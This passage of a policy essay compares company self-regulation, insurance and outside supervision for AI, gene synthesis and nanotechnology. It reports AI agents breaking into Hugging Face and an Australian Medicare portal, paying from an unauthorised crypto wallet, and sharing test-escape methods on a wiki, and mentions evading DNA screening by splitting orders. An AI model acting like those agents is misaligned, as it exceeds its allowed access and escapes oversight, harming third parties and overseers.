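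Some people in this position have asked for such a rule. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company was directing its research towards self-improving AI because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He doubted that greatly accelerating this research was the right choice for the field as a whole, and he wanted "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees of the leading developers asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

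These people know the business well, and a slowdown seems to go against their employers' commercial interests, so their testimony deserves some weight. It is not conclusive, because a company gives up much less by asking for a rule than by slowing down, and a leading developer may be able to comply with the rule more easily than its smaller rivals can.

Companies sometimes hold back on their own. OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed its Astra model after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that by early September OpenAI had begun releasing Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Companies can therefore pause briefly after a public embarrassment despite competition, but a long pause would set them back more. OpenAI estimated that its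 agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked, so a developer that stopped using such tools while its rivals continued would quickly fall behind.

Trout argues that competition also leads companies to spend too little on safety research, because much of the benefit goes to their rivals, who can copy the results without paying for them.

Countries face the same prisoner's dilemma as companies, and a common objection to domestic supervision is that it would let rivals abroad, especially in China, take the lead. This concern is a good reason to seek an agreement between governments and to be wary of a long halt in one country alone. It is a weak argument against checks that take almost no time, such as requiring developers to report incidents or let an inspector read their records.

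Delay can also do harm, since patients die when a cure arrives late. Pethokoukis, in *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, suggests that Joy's article may have done harm by discouraging the American government from pursuing the molecular manufacturing that Drexler had described. He quotes an estimate by Eli Dourado that speeding up mature nanotechnology by one year would be worth about a trillion dollars, even if the technology had only a 1 percent chance of doubling the world's output. That is 1 percent of world output, which was roughly $100 trillion when Dourado wrote.

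The estimate shows that a small chance of a very large benefit can justify a lot of effort, but the same arithmetic applies to a small chance of a very large loss. There is also little evidence that Joy's article held nanotechnology back. Pethokoukis says only that it might have, and scientific doubts like Smalley's could explain the outcome equally well.

Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against dangerous AI built by others. He also thinks there is little time to secure critical computer systems. A supervisor that delayed every model equally would delay the defences along with the threats. But Pachocki concludes that no developer has solved the safety problems well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

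### What companies know and when they tell

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 are unusually good evidence of what a developer knows and when it tells others. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them. In one, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, on 26 June, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

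The delay in reporting the breach of an Australian government website is the best documented, because ministers later released almost 100 pages of emails and messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients'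 records.

The prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The news reached the prime minister's office roughly 92 days after the breach. OpenAI apparently did not notice the breach for up to 54 of those days, then knew for at least 29 without telling Australia, and the government's handling took the last nine. A law requiring prompt reporting would have shortened only the second period. To shorten the first, a supervisor would have had to make the company monitor its agents more closely. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of its evaluation runs and all of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which implies that some of this activity was previously unmonitored.

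The claim that companies learn of dangers first therefore needs some correction. In at least one case, outsiders noticed early and had to work out the rest themselves. From late May, OpenAI's agents used a nearly abandoned German wiki to share answers to their tasks and ways to escape their test environment. A volunteer moderator noticed the traffic in June and began deleting it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors from OpenAI's network began browsing the site on 21 June and that the agents' edits stopped the next day, which suggests that somebody at the company knew. The public learned of it only on 4 September, when independent researchers published a reconstruction from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the episode a day later.

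OpenAI said it had treated such behaviour as a research question to be written up in technical documents, not as a security incident. That may well be true, and the company says it disclosed the Hugging Face breach the day after responding to it. But the explanation also shows how much depends on a company's own classification, even though that classification matters little to a moderator whose site is filling up with thousands of posts.

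Companies can also gain something by publishing. OpenAI promised a disclosure framework, and Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) describes the first reports under it, from mid-September. In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Openness can win trust, and Salvi argued in 2008 that nanotechnology companies wanted regulators to be well informed because uncertainty about the rules made it harder to raise capital, buy insurance and sell products. But OpenAI became more open after outsiders had exposed it and Alabama's attorney general had opened an investigation. It is hard to say how much it would have published otherwise.

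The need to raise money can also discourage candour. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) reports that Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said technology executives were very worried in private but urged one another to keep quiet while they tried to raise "the next trillion dollars". Gates named nobody, so his account is hard to check. Pachocki's essay shows that some senior people do speak openly, though employees with less standing may find it riskier.

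### People who never agreed to the risk

The owner of the cryptocurrency wallet and the wiki's moderator did not choose to take part in OpenAI's tests, and they were not its customers in these incidents. A patient in a drug trial signs a consent form, and a worker in a dangerous trade can at least ask for higher pay. The harm was small this time, but the people affected by a much larger accident would have no choice either.

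The case is clearest for genetics, because an engineered organism can spread to people who have never heard of the company that made it. Joy told Salon in 2000 that anyone who released something deadly into the environment probably could not call it back. For nanotechnology, Kimbrell supported labeling all products, involving the public in decisions, and requiring manufacturers to demonstrate safety before sale. Labels help shoppers avoid a product such as sunscreen, but they don't protect people who live downstream from the factory.

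Consent cannot require every person's agreement, because then nobody could build a road. In practice, people consent to shared risks through elected governments and the laws they make. One objection is that the state may be more dangerous than any company. Governments built the nuclear weapons of the 20th century. More recently, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports.

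One answer is to let a supervisor forbid a dangerous release but not demand a particular use. These powers are separate in law but may be harder to separate in practice, since an official who can block a company's most valuable product can threaten to do so to get something else. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the supervisor's powers narrow, make it explain its decisions publicly and allow appeals to a court. It does not show that companies should decide alone, because an unsupervised company can also abuse its power, and voters cannot remove its directors.

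### Unchecked, state-run and banned

A company is unchecked if it alone decides whether a dangerous project goes ahead. A project is state-run if the government owns it or directs the work, and banned if nobody may carry it out. The four premises support giving someone outside the company the power to refuse permission for a dangerous project, but they do not by themselves justify state ownership or a ban.

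State ownership would leave most of the problems in place. Officials do not personally bear the losses from a catastrophe, governments race one another, and a state laboratory can keep its accidents secret more easily than a company can. The argument for a ban also assumes that no safeguard would make the work safe enough for its benefits to justify the risks. Joy believed this of some technologies, so he called for their relinquishment. Someone who disagrees with him about this can still accept that developers need a supervisor.

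A letter to the leaders of the US Senate, dated 16 September 2026 and published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), makes this more limited demand. Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, signed it along with five individuals. They asked Congress to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards for advanced AI, and to require independent audits. They also wanted states to keep the right to add stricter rules, but did not ask for a ban or public ownership.

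The signatories argued mainly that outsiders lacked information. They wrote that companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models, and that neither lawmakers nor the public could tell whether developers were keeping their promises. OpenAI's record that summer supports the first claim. The signatories gave less weight to liability and competition, which are the better reasons to think openness would not be enough. A company that published every incident on the day it happened would still have rivals to beat and be unable to pay for a catastrophe. The letter also left open which part of government should write the standards, and an agency can come to serve the industry it regulates.

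Joy was less worried about companies than this argument might suggest. In April 2000, soon after the biotechnology company Celera announced that it had finished sequencing the human genome, an interviewer for Salon's *Killjoy* asked him how to keep such companies in check. "I'm not worried about the commercial companies," he said, but he feared "crazy people" who would be able to design new diseases on their own computers. He thought managing many companies with disastrous technology in their laboratories would be difficult but conceivable, while managing every person in the world was inconceivable. Companies "clearly have to behave", he said, but he did not think they could keep the technology away from individuals.

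If Joy was right, supervising companies will not remove the danger he feared most, but it may reduce that danger because individuals often get their tools, including frontier AI models and synthetic DNA, from companies. Gates wants mandatory reviews of any AI system that could help someone make a pandemic pathogen. These reviews would apply to developers in order to stop their users from making one.

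## Supervision by the companies themselves and by insurers

Companies that sell AI models or synthetic DNA already refuse some customers and requests. Such refusals would be the main form of supervision under self-regulation, in which companies or professions write and enforce their own rules. All three GNR industries have tried self-regulation. Joy came to want a stronger system, in which companies doing dangerous work would have to insure against catastrophe and insurers would set the price.

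### The case for self-regulation

Companies can act faster than governments, since a company can rewrite an internal rule in weeks. According to Rejeski's *Public Policy on the Technological Frontier*, the time needed to bring a high-tech product to market in the United States fell from 18 months in 1993 to 10 months in 1998, while a single study of a technology by a body such as the National Academy of Sciences could take two years.

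Early laws can also contain mistakes that are hard to remove. In 2004 Congress made it a crime, punishable by 25 years to life, to make the smallpox virus without permission. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) explains that the definition covered any virus with at least 85 percent of the smallpox gene sequence. That arguably included vaccinia, the virus used as the smallpox vaccine, so DNA suppliers feared that filling an ordinary order might make them accomplices to the crime. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended repeal. A company that had put the same definition into its own screening rules could have corrected it at once.

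The technology control dilemma is that nobody knows enough to choose the right controls when a technology is new, and by the time its problems appear, it is too entrenched to change without major disruption. For this reason, Paddock, in *An Integrated Approach to Nanotechnology Governance*, recommends voluntary programmes as a transitional tool. Fésüs (2009), in *Remarks on the emerging regulation methods of emerging nanotechnologies*, similarly wants voluntary commitments first and formal law once a technology has stabilised. Both support self-regulation at the start but not as a permanent arrangement.

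Company rules can also cross borders more easily than national laws. China has no national guidance on screening DNA orders, but Hopkins reports that two big Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to an international industry group and attest that they screen.

Companies know how they make their products but not necessarily how those products affect people, so the claim that they know their technology best is only partly true. Paddock cites a survey of nanotechnology firms in New England in which nearly every firm, large or small, lacked clear information on the health and environmental risks of its materials. A company without that information cannot supervise itself well, even if it wants to.

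### Voluntary reporting on nanotechnology

In January 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to tell it about the nanoscale materials they made, imported or used. Its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program had a basic part, in which companies sent in information they already had, and an in-depth part, in which they would work with the agency to produce new test data. The EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoted the program at over 30 meetings.

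By December 2008, 29 companies and associations, including BASF, Dow, DuPont and General Electric, had reported on 123 materials, according to the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009). Only four companies had joined the program's in-depth part. A similar British scheme had received 11 submissions in a little over two years.

To find out what was missing, the EPA compared these reports with a commercial catalogue of nanomaterials and an inventory of consumer products. It concluded that companies had left out about 90 percent of the materials likely to be on sale. The estimate is rough, because the catalogue included foreign sellers and research supplies, and the inventory relied on manufacturers' own claims. But even if half of the listed materials were not on the market, and all of these were among the unreported ones, companies would still have left out 80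 percent of the materials that were on the market.

Most of the reports that did arrive described a material's properties and uses, but very few included studies of its toxicity or of what happened to it in the environment. The EPA inferred that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". Cost is one likely reason. Rejeski cites an estimate that assessing just 190 nanomaterials would cost between $249 million and almost $1.2 billion. A company that paid for its share of the testing might also discover something that hurt its sales, while a competitor that did no testing would have no such findings to disclose.

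The agency nevertheless considered the programme a success, with some justification. It learned how companies handled these materials and identified several that should already have notified it about their carbon nanotubes and fullerenes (tubes and cages of carbon atoms). But the scheme was much less useful as a substitute for legal powers than as a supplement to them, and the EPA did not issue a compulsory reporting rule for nanomaterials until 2017.

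Carbon nanotubes show how a long voluntary period can leave a risk unresolved. An industrial hygienist warned in 1992 that fibres of this kind might harm workers' lungs, and later research found that nanotubes can cause asbestos-like damage. Rejeski counts more than 15 years between the first warning and regulatory action, during which the government spent little on resolving the question and some researchers and developers played down the risk.

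The chemical company DuPont and the campaigning group Environmental Defense published a more demanding scheme, the Nano Risk Framework, in 2007. A company using it describes a material and its uses, profiles its hazards and likely exposures from manufacture to disposal, evaluates the risks, chooses how to control them, records its decision and revisits it as evidence emerges. Where data are missing, the company must assume a reasonable worst case. This gives it a reason to test the material, since good results let it replace that assumption.

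DuPont applied the framework to its own products, but no other company had to, and nobody outside the company had the authority to check the results. A coalition of trade unions and environmental groups rejected the draft, fearing it would delay legislation. Environmental Defense also considered voluntary action insufficient. In *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009), it criticised the government's scheme for producing limited information on a small fraction of the materials in use.

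### Screening orders for DNA

Gene-synthesis companies have the best record of self-regulation in the GNR fields. Companies that screen compare each ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and they also check the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* describes the emerging consensus on customer checks. The supplier verifies every customer's identity. If the order contains a "sequence of concern" (one that could help someone build a dangerous agent), the supplier also establishes that the customer is a legitimate user with a legitimate purpose.

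Some companies began screening before any government asked them to. Blue Heron Biotech tested screening software after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a short fragment of the smallpox genome, which was delivered to a house in London. This showed the whole industry how a scandal might begin. That summer seven companies formed a consortium, partly to prevent misuse and partly to lobby against badly drafted laws like the smallpox statute. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

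Competition then threatened to lower the standard. In 2009 a group of mostly German suppliers was about to adopt a code under which human experts would examine suspicious matches. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed a cheaper method that relied only on automatic comparison with a list. Critics objected that this was weaker than what many suppliers already did, and Epstein and colleagues report that its backers had withdrawn the proposal by September. That November the same two companies helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol is still the industry's main standard. Peer pressure worked in this case, where the industry was small and the companies knew one another's methods.

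The consortium now has 36 member companies with about 80 percent of the world market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. But a person looking for a careless supplier needs to find only one. Hopkins reports that by 2024 major suppliers commonly screened, but smaller ones were inconsistent. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad and colleagues (2026) treat screening by more than 80 percent of *companies* as a goal for 2030.

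Cost keeps some suppliers from screening. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* calls it a major barrier and cites an estimate of £0.95 for checking the customer behind each gene-length order. The sum is small, but a supplier that skips the check saves it on every such order and also delivers faster. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* points out that there is no agreed way to verify that a supplier screens effectively, so customers and regulators cannot easily tell which suppliers do.

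Screening is now partly compulsory in the United States. A White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. According to NTI, these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The standards agency NIST will test the screening tools. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

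Screening remains voluntary for everyone else, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for it. Britain has voluntary guidance. A European proposal would allow fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue, and Hopkins expects it to be adopted in 2027.

Drew Endy of Stanford University called the American change real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed it but noted that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Monrad and colleagues warn that new assembly techniques have made this evasion more practical. A single supplier cannot detect it because it sees only its own orders. As early as 2004, the geneticist George Church proposed a clearinghouse to look for related orders across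 suppliers.

Unusually, much of the industry wants a law. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the entire US market. In an open letter that June, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), researchers, security experts and former White House officials also called for compulsory screening. The suppliers have a commercial motive, since they already pay for screening and a law would impose the same cost on their cheaper rivals. Hopkins warns that the burden would be heavier for small companies than for large ones. But these suppliers also have the most experience of self-regulation, and their support for a law is evidence that it has reached its limit.

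### AI developers' safety frameworks

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks in which they name dangerous abilities a model could have, promise to test for them, and list the safeguards required for any model that has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks.

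Anthropic and OpenAI tie safeguards to what a model can do, so they are supposed to act before anyone is hurt. One threshold in the 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy was the ability to significantly help a person with a basic technical background make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that reached this threshold needed stronger barriers against misuse and better protection against theft. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels. A model rated "high" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "critical" also needs them during development.

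Anthropic provided the clearest case of a company keeping its promise. In May 2025 it applied the stronger safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, although its tests had not shown this. About a week earlier, however, it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model against theft by sophisticated insiders.

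Other developers missed deadlines. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the model's safety documentation only weeks later, and 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it would complete its framework by May 2025 and did so in August. These were lapses in paperwork, and both companies eventually published the documents. But outsiders could catch the lapses only because the companies had made specific public promises, an advantage of written frameworks over general assurances.

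Changes to the promises themselves are more serious. OpenAI's 2025 revision allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training whenever it could not have adequate safeguards ready. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

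Anthropic's reasoning may be correct, but it undermines self-regulation as a way to prevent a catastrophe. A promise to stop matters most when a company has strong commercial reasons to continue, and competition makes those reasons strongest just when a model is powerful enough to be dangerous. If the company can withdraw the promise at that point, a supervisor cannot rely on it.

The developer also evaluates its own models. OpenAI rated its model Astra "critical", but this did not prevent the release because the company may proceed once it judges its safeguards adequate. OpenAI's agents escaped that same summer, which is a good reason to want a second opinion, perhaps from evaluators working inside the company.

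### Joy's insurance proposal

In 2003 Joy told Wired that he had written a book of prescriptions but was not satisfied with them. JohnHeron's *Bill Joy in NYT* describes his next proposal, taken from a *New York Times Magazine* profile. Joy said that markets were very good at "go" but "not very good at stop". Under his proposal, businesses would have to insure against catastrophe if their peers judged their research risky, and guilds of scientists could withhold dangerous information, such as the genetic code of the plague. A company might then fail because a guild refused it data, its premiums were too high or the liabilities frightened its investors.

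By 2006 he was presenting insurance as an alternative to much regulation. In *How much do we need to know?*, an interview with Huang (2006), he suggested that society could "price catastrophe into the cost of doing business". Dangerous products would become expensive, and companies would withdraw the most expensive ones. Even medicines would reach the market based on an economic estimate of their risk instead of a regulator's evaluation of their safety.

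Compulsory insurance is attractive because even a company that could never pay for a disaster would have to pay for the risk every year, before anything went wrong. An insurer with its own money at stake can also inspect the company and refuse cover until the company fixes any faults.

The first difficulty is setting the price. Insurers of cars and houses estimate future losses from millions of past ones, but nobody has such data for an engineered epidemic or an AI catastrophe. Suppose that ten developers operate for five years without a disaster. That record would be expected if each developer's annual risk were 1 in 10,000, but it would still have a 5 percent chance of occurring if the risk were almost 6 percent. For $20 billion of cover, the fair premium for each developer would be $2 million a year at the lower risk and about $1.2 billion at the higher. An insurer could not tell from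 the record which premium to charge, so the price would depend on expert judgement, much as a regulator's decision does.

The second is the limit on cover, which Trout put at roughly $20 billion. The invented company in the previous section would not spend $5 million a year to halve its 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. If the law made that company buy $20 billion of cover at a fair price, the safety measure would cut its premium by $1 million a year. This would raise the measure's yearly benefit to the company from $500,000 in avoided expected losses to $1.5 million, still well below the $5 million cost. An insurer could make the measure a condition of cover, but it too would count only the first $20 billion of harm.

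Nuclear power shows how governments have dealt with that limit. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover per reactor, so the government promised another $500 million. Today each American plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors must contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. If the pool runs out, Congress decides what to do. The arrangement guarantees victims some compensation and gives each operator a financial interest in the safety of the others, but it caps what the industry must pay, so the public carries the risk of the worst accidents. The government has never relied on premiums alone to keep reactors safe, and also licenses and inspects them.

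Insurers have been cautious about AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded claims involving AI, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Standard exclusions for generative AI became available to American liability insurers in January 2026. Insurers worry especially about simultaneous losses. An insurer can survive one very large claim, but if thousands of businesses use the same model, one fault could produce thousands of claims at once, and spreading risk across many customers would no longer protect the insurer.

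Some specialist insurers, by contrast, are starting to cover AI risks. Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform badly, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI agents, ties its cover to audits against a safety standard. These policies mainly protect businesses that use AI from fairly ordinary losses. They may lead to useful data and better testing, but they do not insure the public against a catastrophe.

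Trout still thinks that insurance could make frontier AI safer, though not if governments leave it to the market. He suggests requiring developers to insure specifically against catastrophes, through a specialised insurer or one that they own jointly. He would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owned, because it would only be moving its own money around. In a joint insurer, each developer would pay for the others' carelessness and so have a reason to inspect them. This proposal is closer to the nuclear pool than to Joy's "less regulation", since a government would have to impose the requirement, define the risks and probably cover the largest losses.

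Insurance also has little direct effect on the people Joy feared most, because terrorists do not buy it, but it could affect their suppliers. If DNA companies had to carry catastrophe insurance, insurers could charge more to those that did not screen orders, including the private-market suppliers that the 2026 American policy leaves out.

### When voluntary rules have worked

The American nuclear industry is also one of the most successful examples of self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect and grade their plants. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributes much of its influence to the operators' belief that another accident anywhere could put them all out of business. INPO showed chief executives how their plants compared with everyone else's, and it could turn to the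 Nuclear Regulatory Commission if an operator refused to improve.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began with a similar motive after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, but in its early years it had no outside inspections or real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable non-members. Membership could improve a company's image even if the company did not change its behaviour.

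Self-regulation in gene synthesis had some of INPO's advantages, since a few companies dominated the market, feared a scandal that would hurt them all and expected legislation if they did nothing. But there were no inspections, and a supplier could stay outside the consortium. The EPA had to persuade a much larger and more varied set of companies to take part in its nanotechnology programme, and companies lost nothing by ignoring it.

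Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and the public would probably blame all of them for a disaster at one, so they have the same reason to watch one another that nuclear plant operators had. But their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, does not inspect and grade its members as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations does, and it has no regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to turn to when a member will not improve.

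## Supervision by scientists, outside evaluators and citizens' panels

Independent scientists could carry out the inspections that the Frontier Model Forum does not. They understand the work well enough to judge its dangers and do not profit from its products, which may be why the public prefers them to companies as supervisors. People who live near a laboratory do not profit either, but someone must first explain the science to them. How well either group can supervise depends on who chooses its members, what they are allowed to see and what they have the power to stop.

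### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1973 researchers in California put such DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Some biologists worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. The National Academy of Sciences turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed an experiment of this kind. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses. This moratorium had no legal force, but no scientist is known to have broken it.

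In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could face ruinous lawsuits if somebody fell ill, which seems to have made agreement easier. Berg and the other organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

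The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee advised on the rules and reviewed the riskier experiments. Almost all the early members were scientists, but at the end of 1978 the government enlarged the committee to 25 and brought in more people from law, ethics and public affairs.

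The guidelines bound laboratories that took NIH money, which the agency could withdraw. Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, lost some of his federal funding after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without approval. Private firms followed the guidelines only if they chose to. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978 and passed none. The White House policy of November 2026 on DNA screening also leaves private firms free to choose whether to comply.

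The NIH also relied on laboratories to report their own mistakes. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing others to copy the rat insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that the agency had not yet certified. The scientists destroyed the copies when they realised their mistake, but the public learned of the mistake only that autumn, from a journalist at *Science*.

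The agency loosened the rules from 1978 onwards. In one set of experiments, scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Half a century later, there is no known epidemic from recombinant DNA. The precautions may have helped, but the mouse experiments suggest that the danger was smaller than Berg's committee had feared. Starting with strict rules and relaxing them as evidence arrived delayed some laboratories by a few years, which was a modest drawback when nobody knew how dangerous the research was.

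These scientists had less to gain from sales than most of their successors. In *Governing innovation*, Jasanoff describes how the American government after 1945 paid for basic research and left scientists largely to regulate themselves. She lists closer ties with corporations among the causes of this arrangement's decline. Such ties formed quickly in this field. Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

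### The residents' panel in Cambridge

The people of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had no say in who went to Asilomar. In the summer of 1976 they learned that Harvard planned a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments the new guidelines allowed. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and in July the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend such work for three months. The council later extended the suspension.

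The city manager then appointed a panel of residents, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Its chair was a heating-oil dealer and former mayor, and the other members included a doctor, a structural engineer and a nun who worked at a hospital. None of them did recombinant DNA research. They met for about four months, questioned scientists on both sides and held a mock trial in which the two sides cross-examined each other.

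In January 1977 the panel unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines. It also wanted laboratories to monitor their workers' health and test their bacteria more thoroughly, and it wanted the city to have its own biohazards committee. In February the council enacted most of these recommendations. The ordinance covered all recombinant DNA research in the city, whoever paid for it. The council had acted on the advice of laypeople to set rules for research that Congress had left uncovered.

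About seven months after the first hearing, the panel reached much the same judgement as the NIH, though critics had expected frightened residents to ban the work. Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. But the city was unusual because its residents could call on scientists from two leading universities who disagreed with one another in public, and because the laboratories were within its borders. A town council has no comparable power over an AI model that a company trains in another state.

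Nanotechnology has had similar panels with less authority. In 2005 a "NanoJury" of about 20 people in West Yorkshire heard expert witnesses and made recommendations, but no public body had to act on them. Cambridge itself considered a nanotechnology ordinance. Its public health department consulted a committee of experts and residents and in 2008 recommended an inventory of the firms and laboratories handling nanomaterials instead of a new law.

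### Britain's committee on genetically modified crops

Expert committees can only answer the questions that governments give them. In 1990 the British government created the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment to assess genetically modified (GM) organisms before anyone planted or sold them. For *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues interviewed people who had worked on GM regulation, including the committee's former chairman, to see what nanotechnology's regulators could learn from them.

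The committee judged one crop at a time. The chairman explained that a single insect-resistant variety might cover a small part of the country and do little harm to insects or the birds that eat them, but that the effect would be enormous if every farmer grew such crops. "Where is the mechanism to put it all together?" he asked. Another former member said that the committee had set such strict conditions for field trials that the trials revealed little about what would happen on commercial farms.

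Many members of the public had other worries, such as corporate control of food or the loss of choice in shops. These objections were outside the committee's remit, so opponents had to present them as arguments about safety. The chairman also believed that ministers wanted a system that would spare them from making decisions, and that they could blame the scientists for anything contentious. A government that appoints experts to supervise AI could use them in the same way, for example by asking them whether a model is safe when the dispute is about who should own it.

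### The call not to build mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars. Immune systems, viruses that infect bacteria and many antibiotics work by fitting the shapes of natural molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium.

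In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world. They published a technical report of almost 300 pages alongside the warning. Some of them, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had worked towards creating mirror cells but had given up that goal. The group asked others not to create mirror organisms, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless compelling evidence showed that these organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They thought building one was at least a decade away.

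This is the closest that scientists have recently come to relinquishment in Joy's sense. Relinquishment is also easier here than in most cases, because no company sells a mirror organism and no laboratory can yet make one. Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where research should stop, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium that year. The hardest question concerns work that falls short of a living cell. Mirror-image proteins could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, has argued that fear of the organism should not stop research on the molecules.

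The signatories chose themselves, as Berg's committee largely had. They could abandon their own projects and persuade funders, but they could not inspect a laboratory that kept its work secret.

### Science guilds and secret findings

Joy's insurance proposal would also let guilds of scientists withhold dangerous information. As JohnHeron recounts, Joy was alarmed that researchers had assembled a polio virus in a laboratory and that anybody could find the plague genome on the web. Some scientists replied that Joy, a software writer, was not qualified to judge biotechnology.

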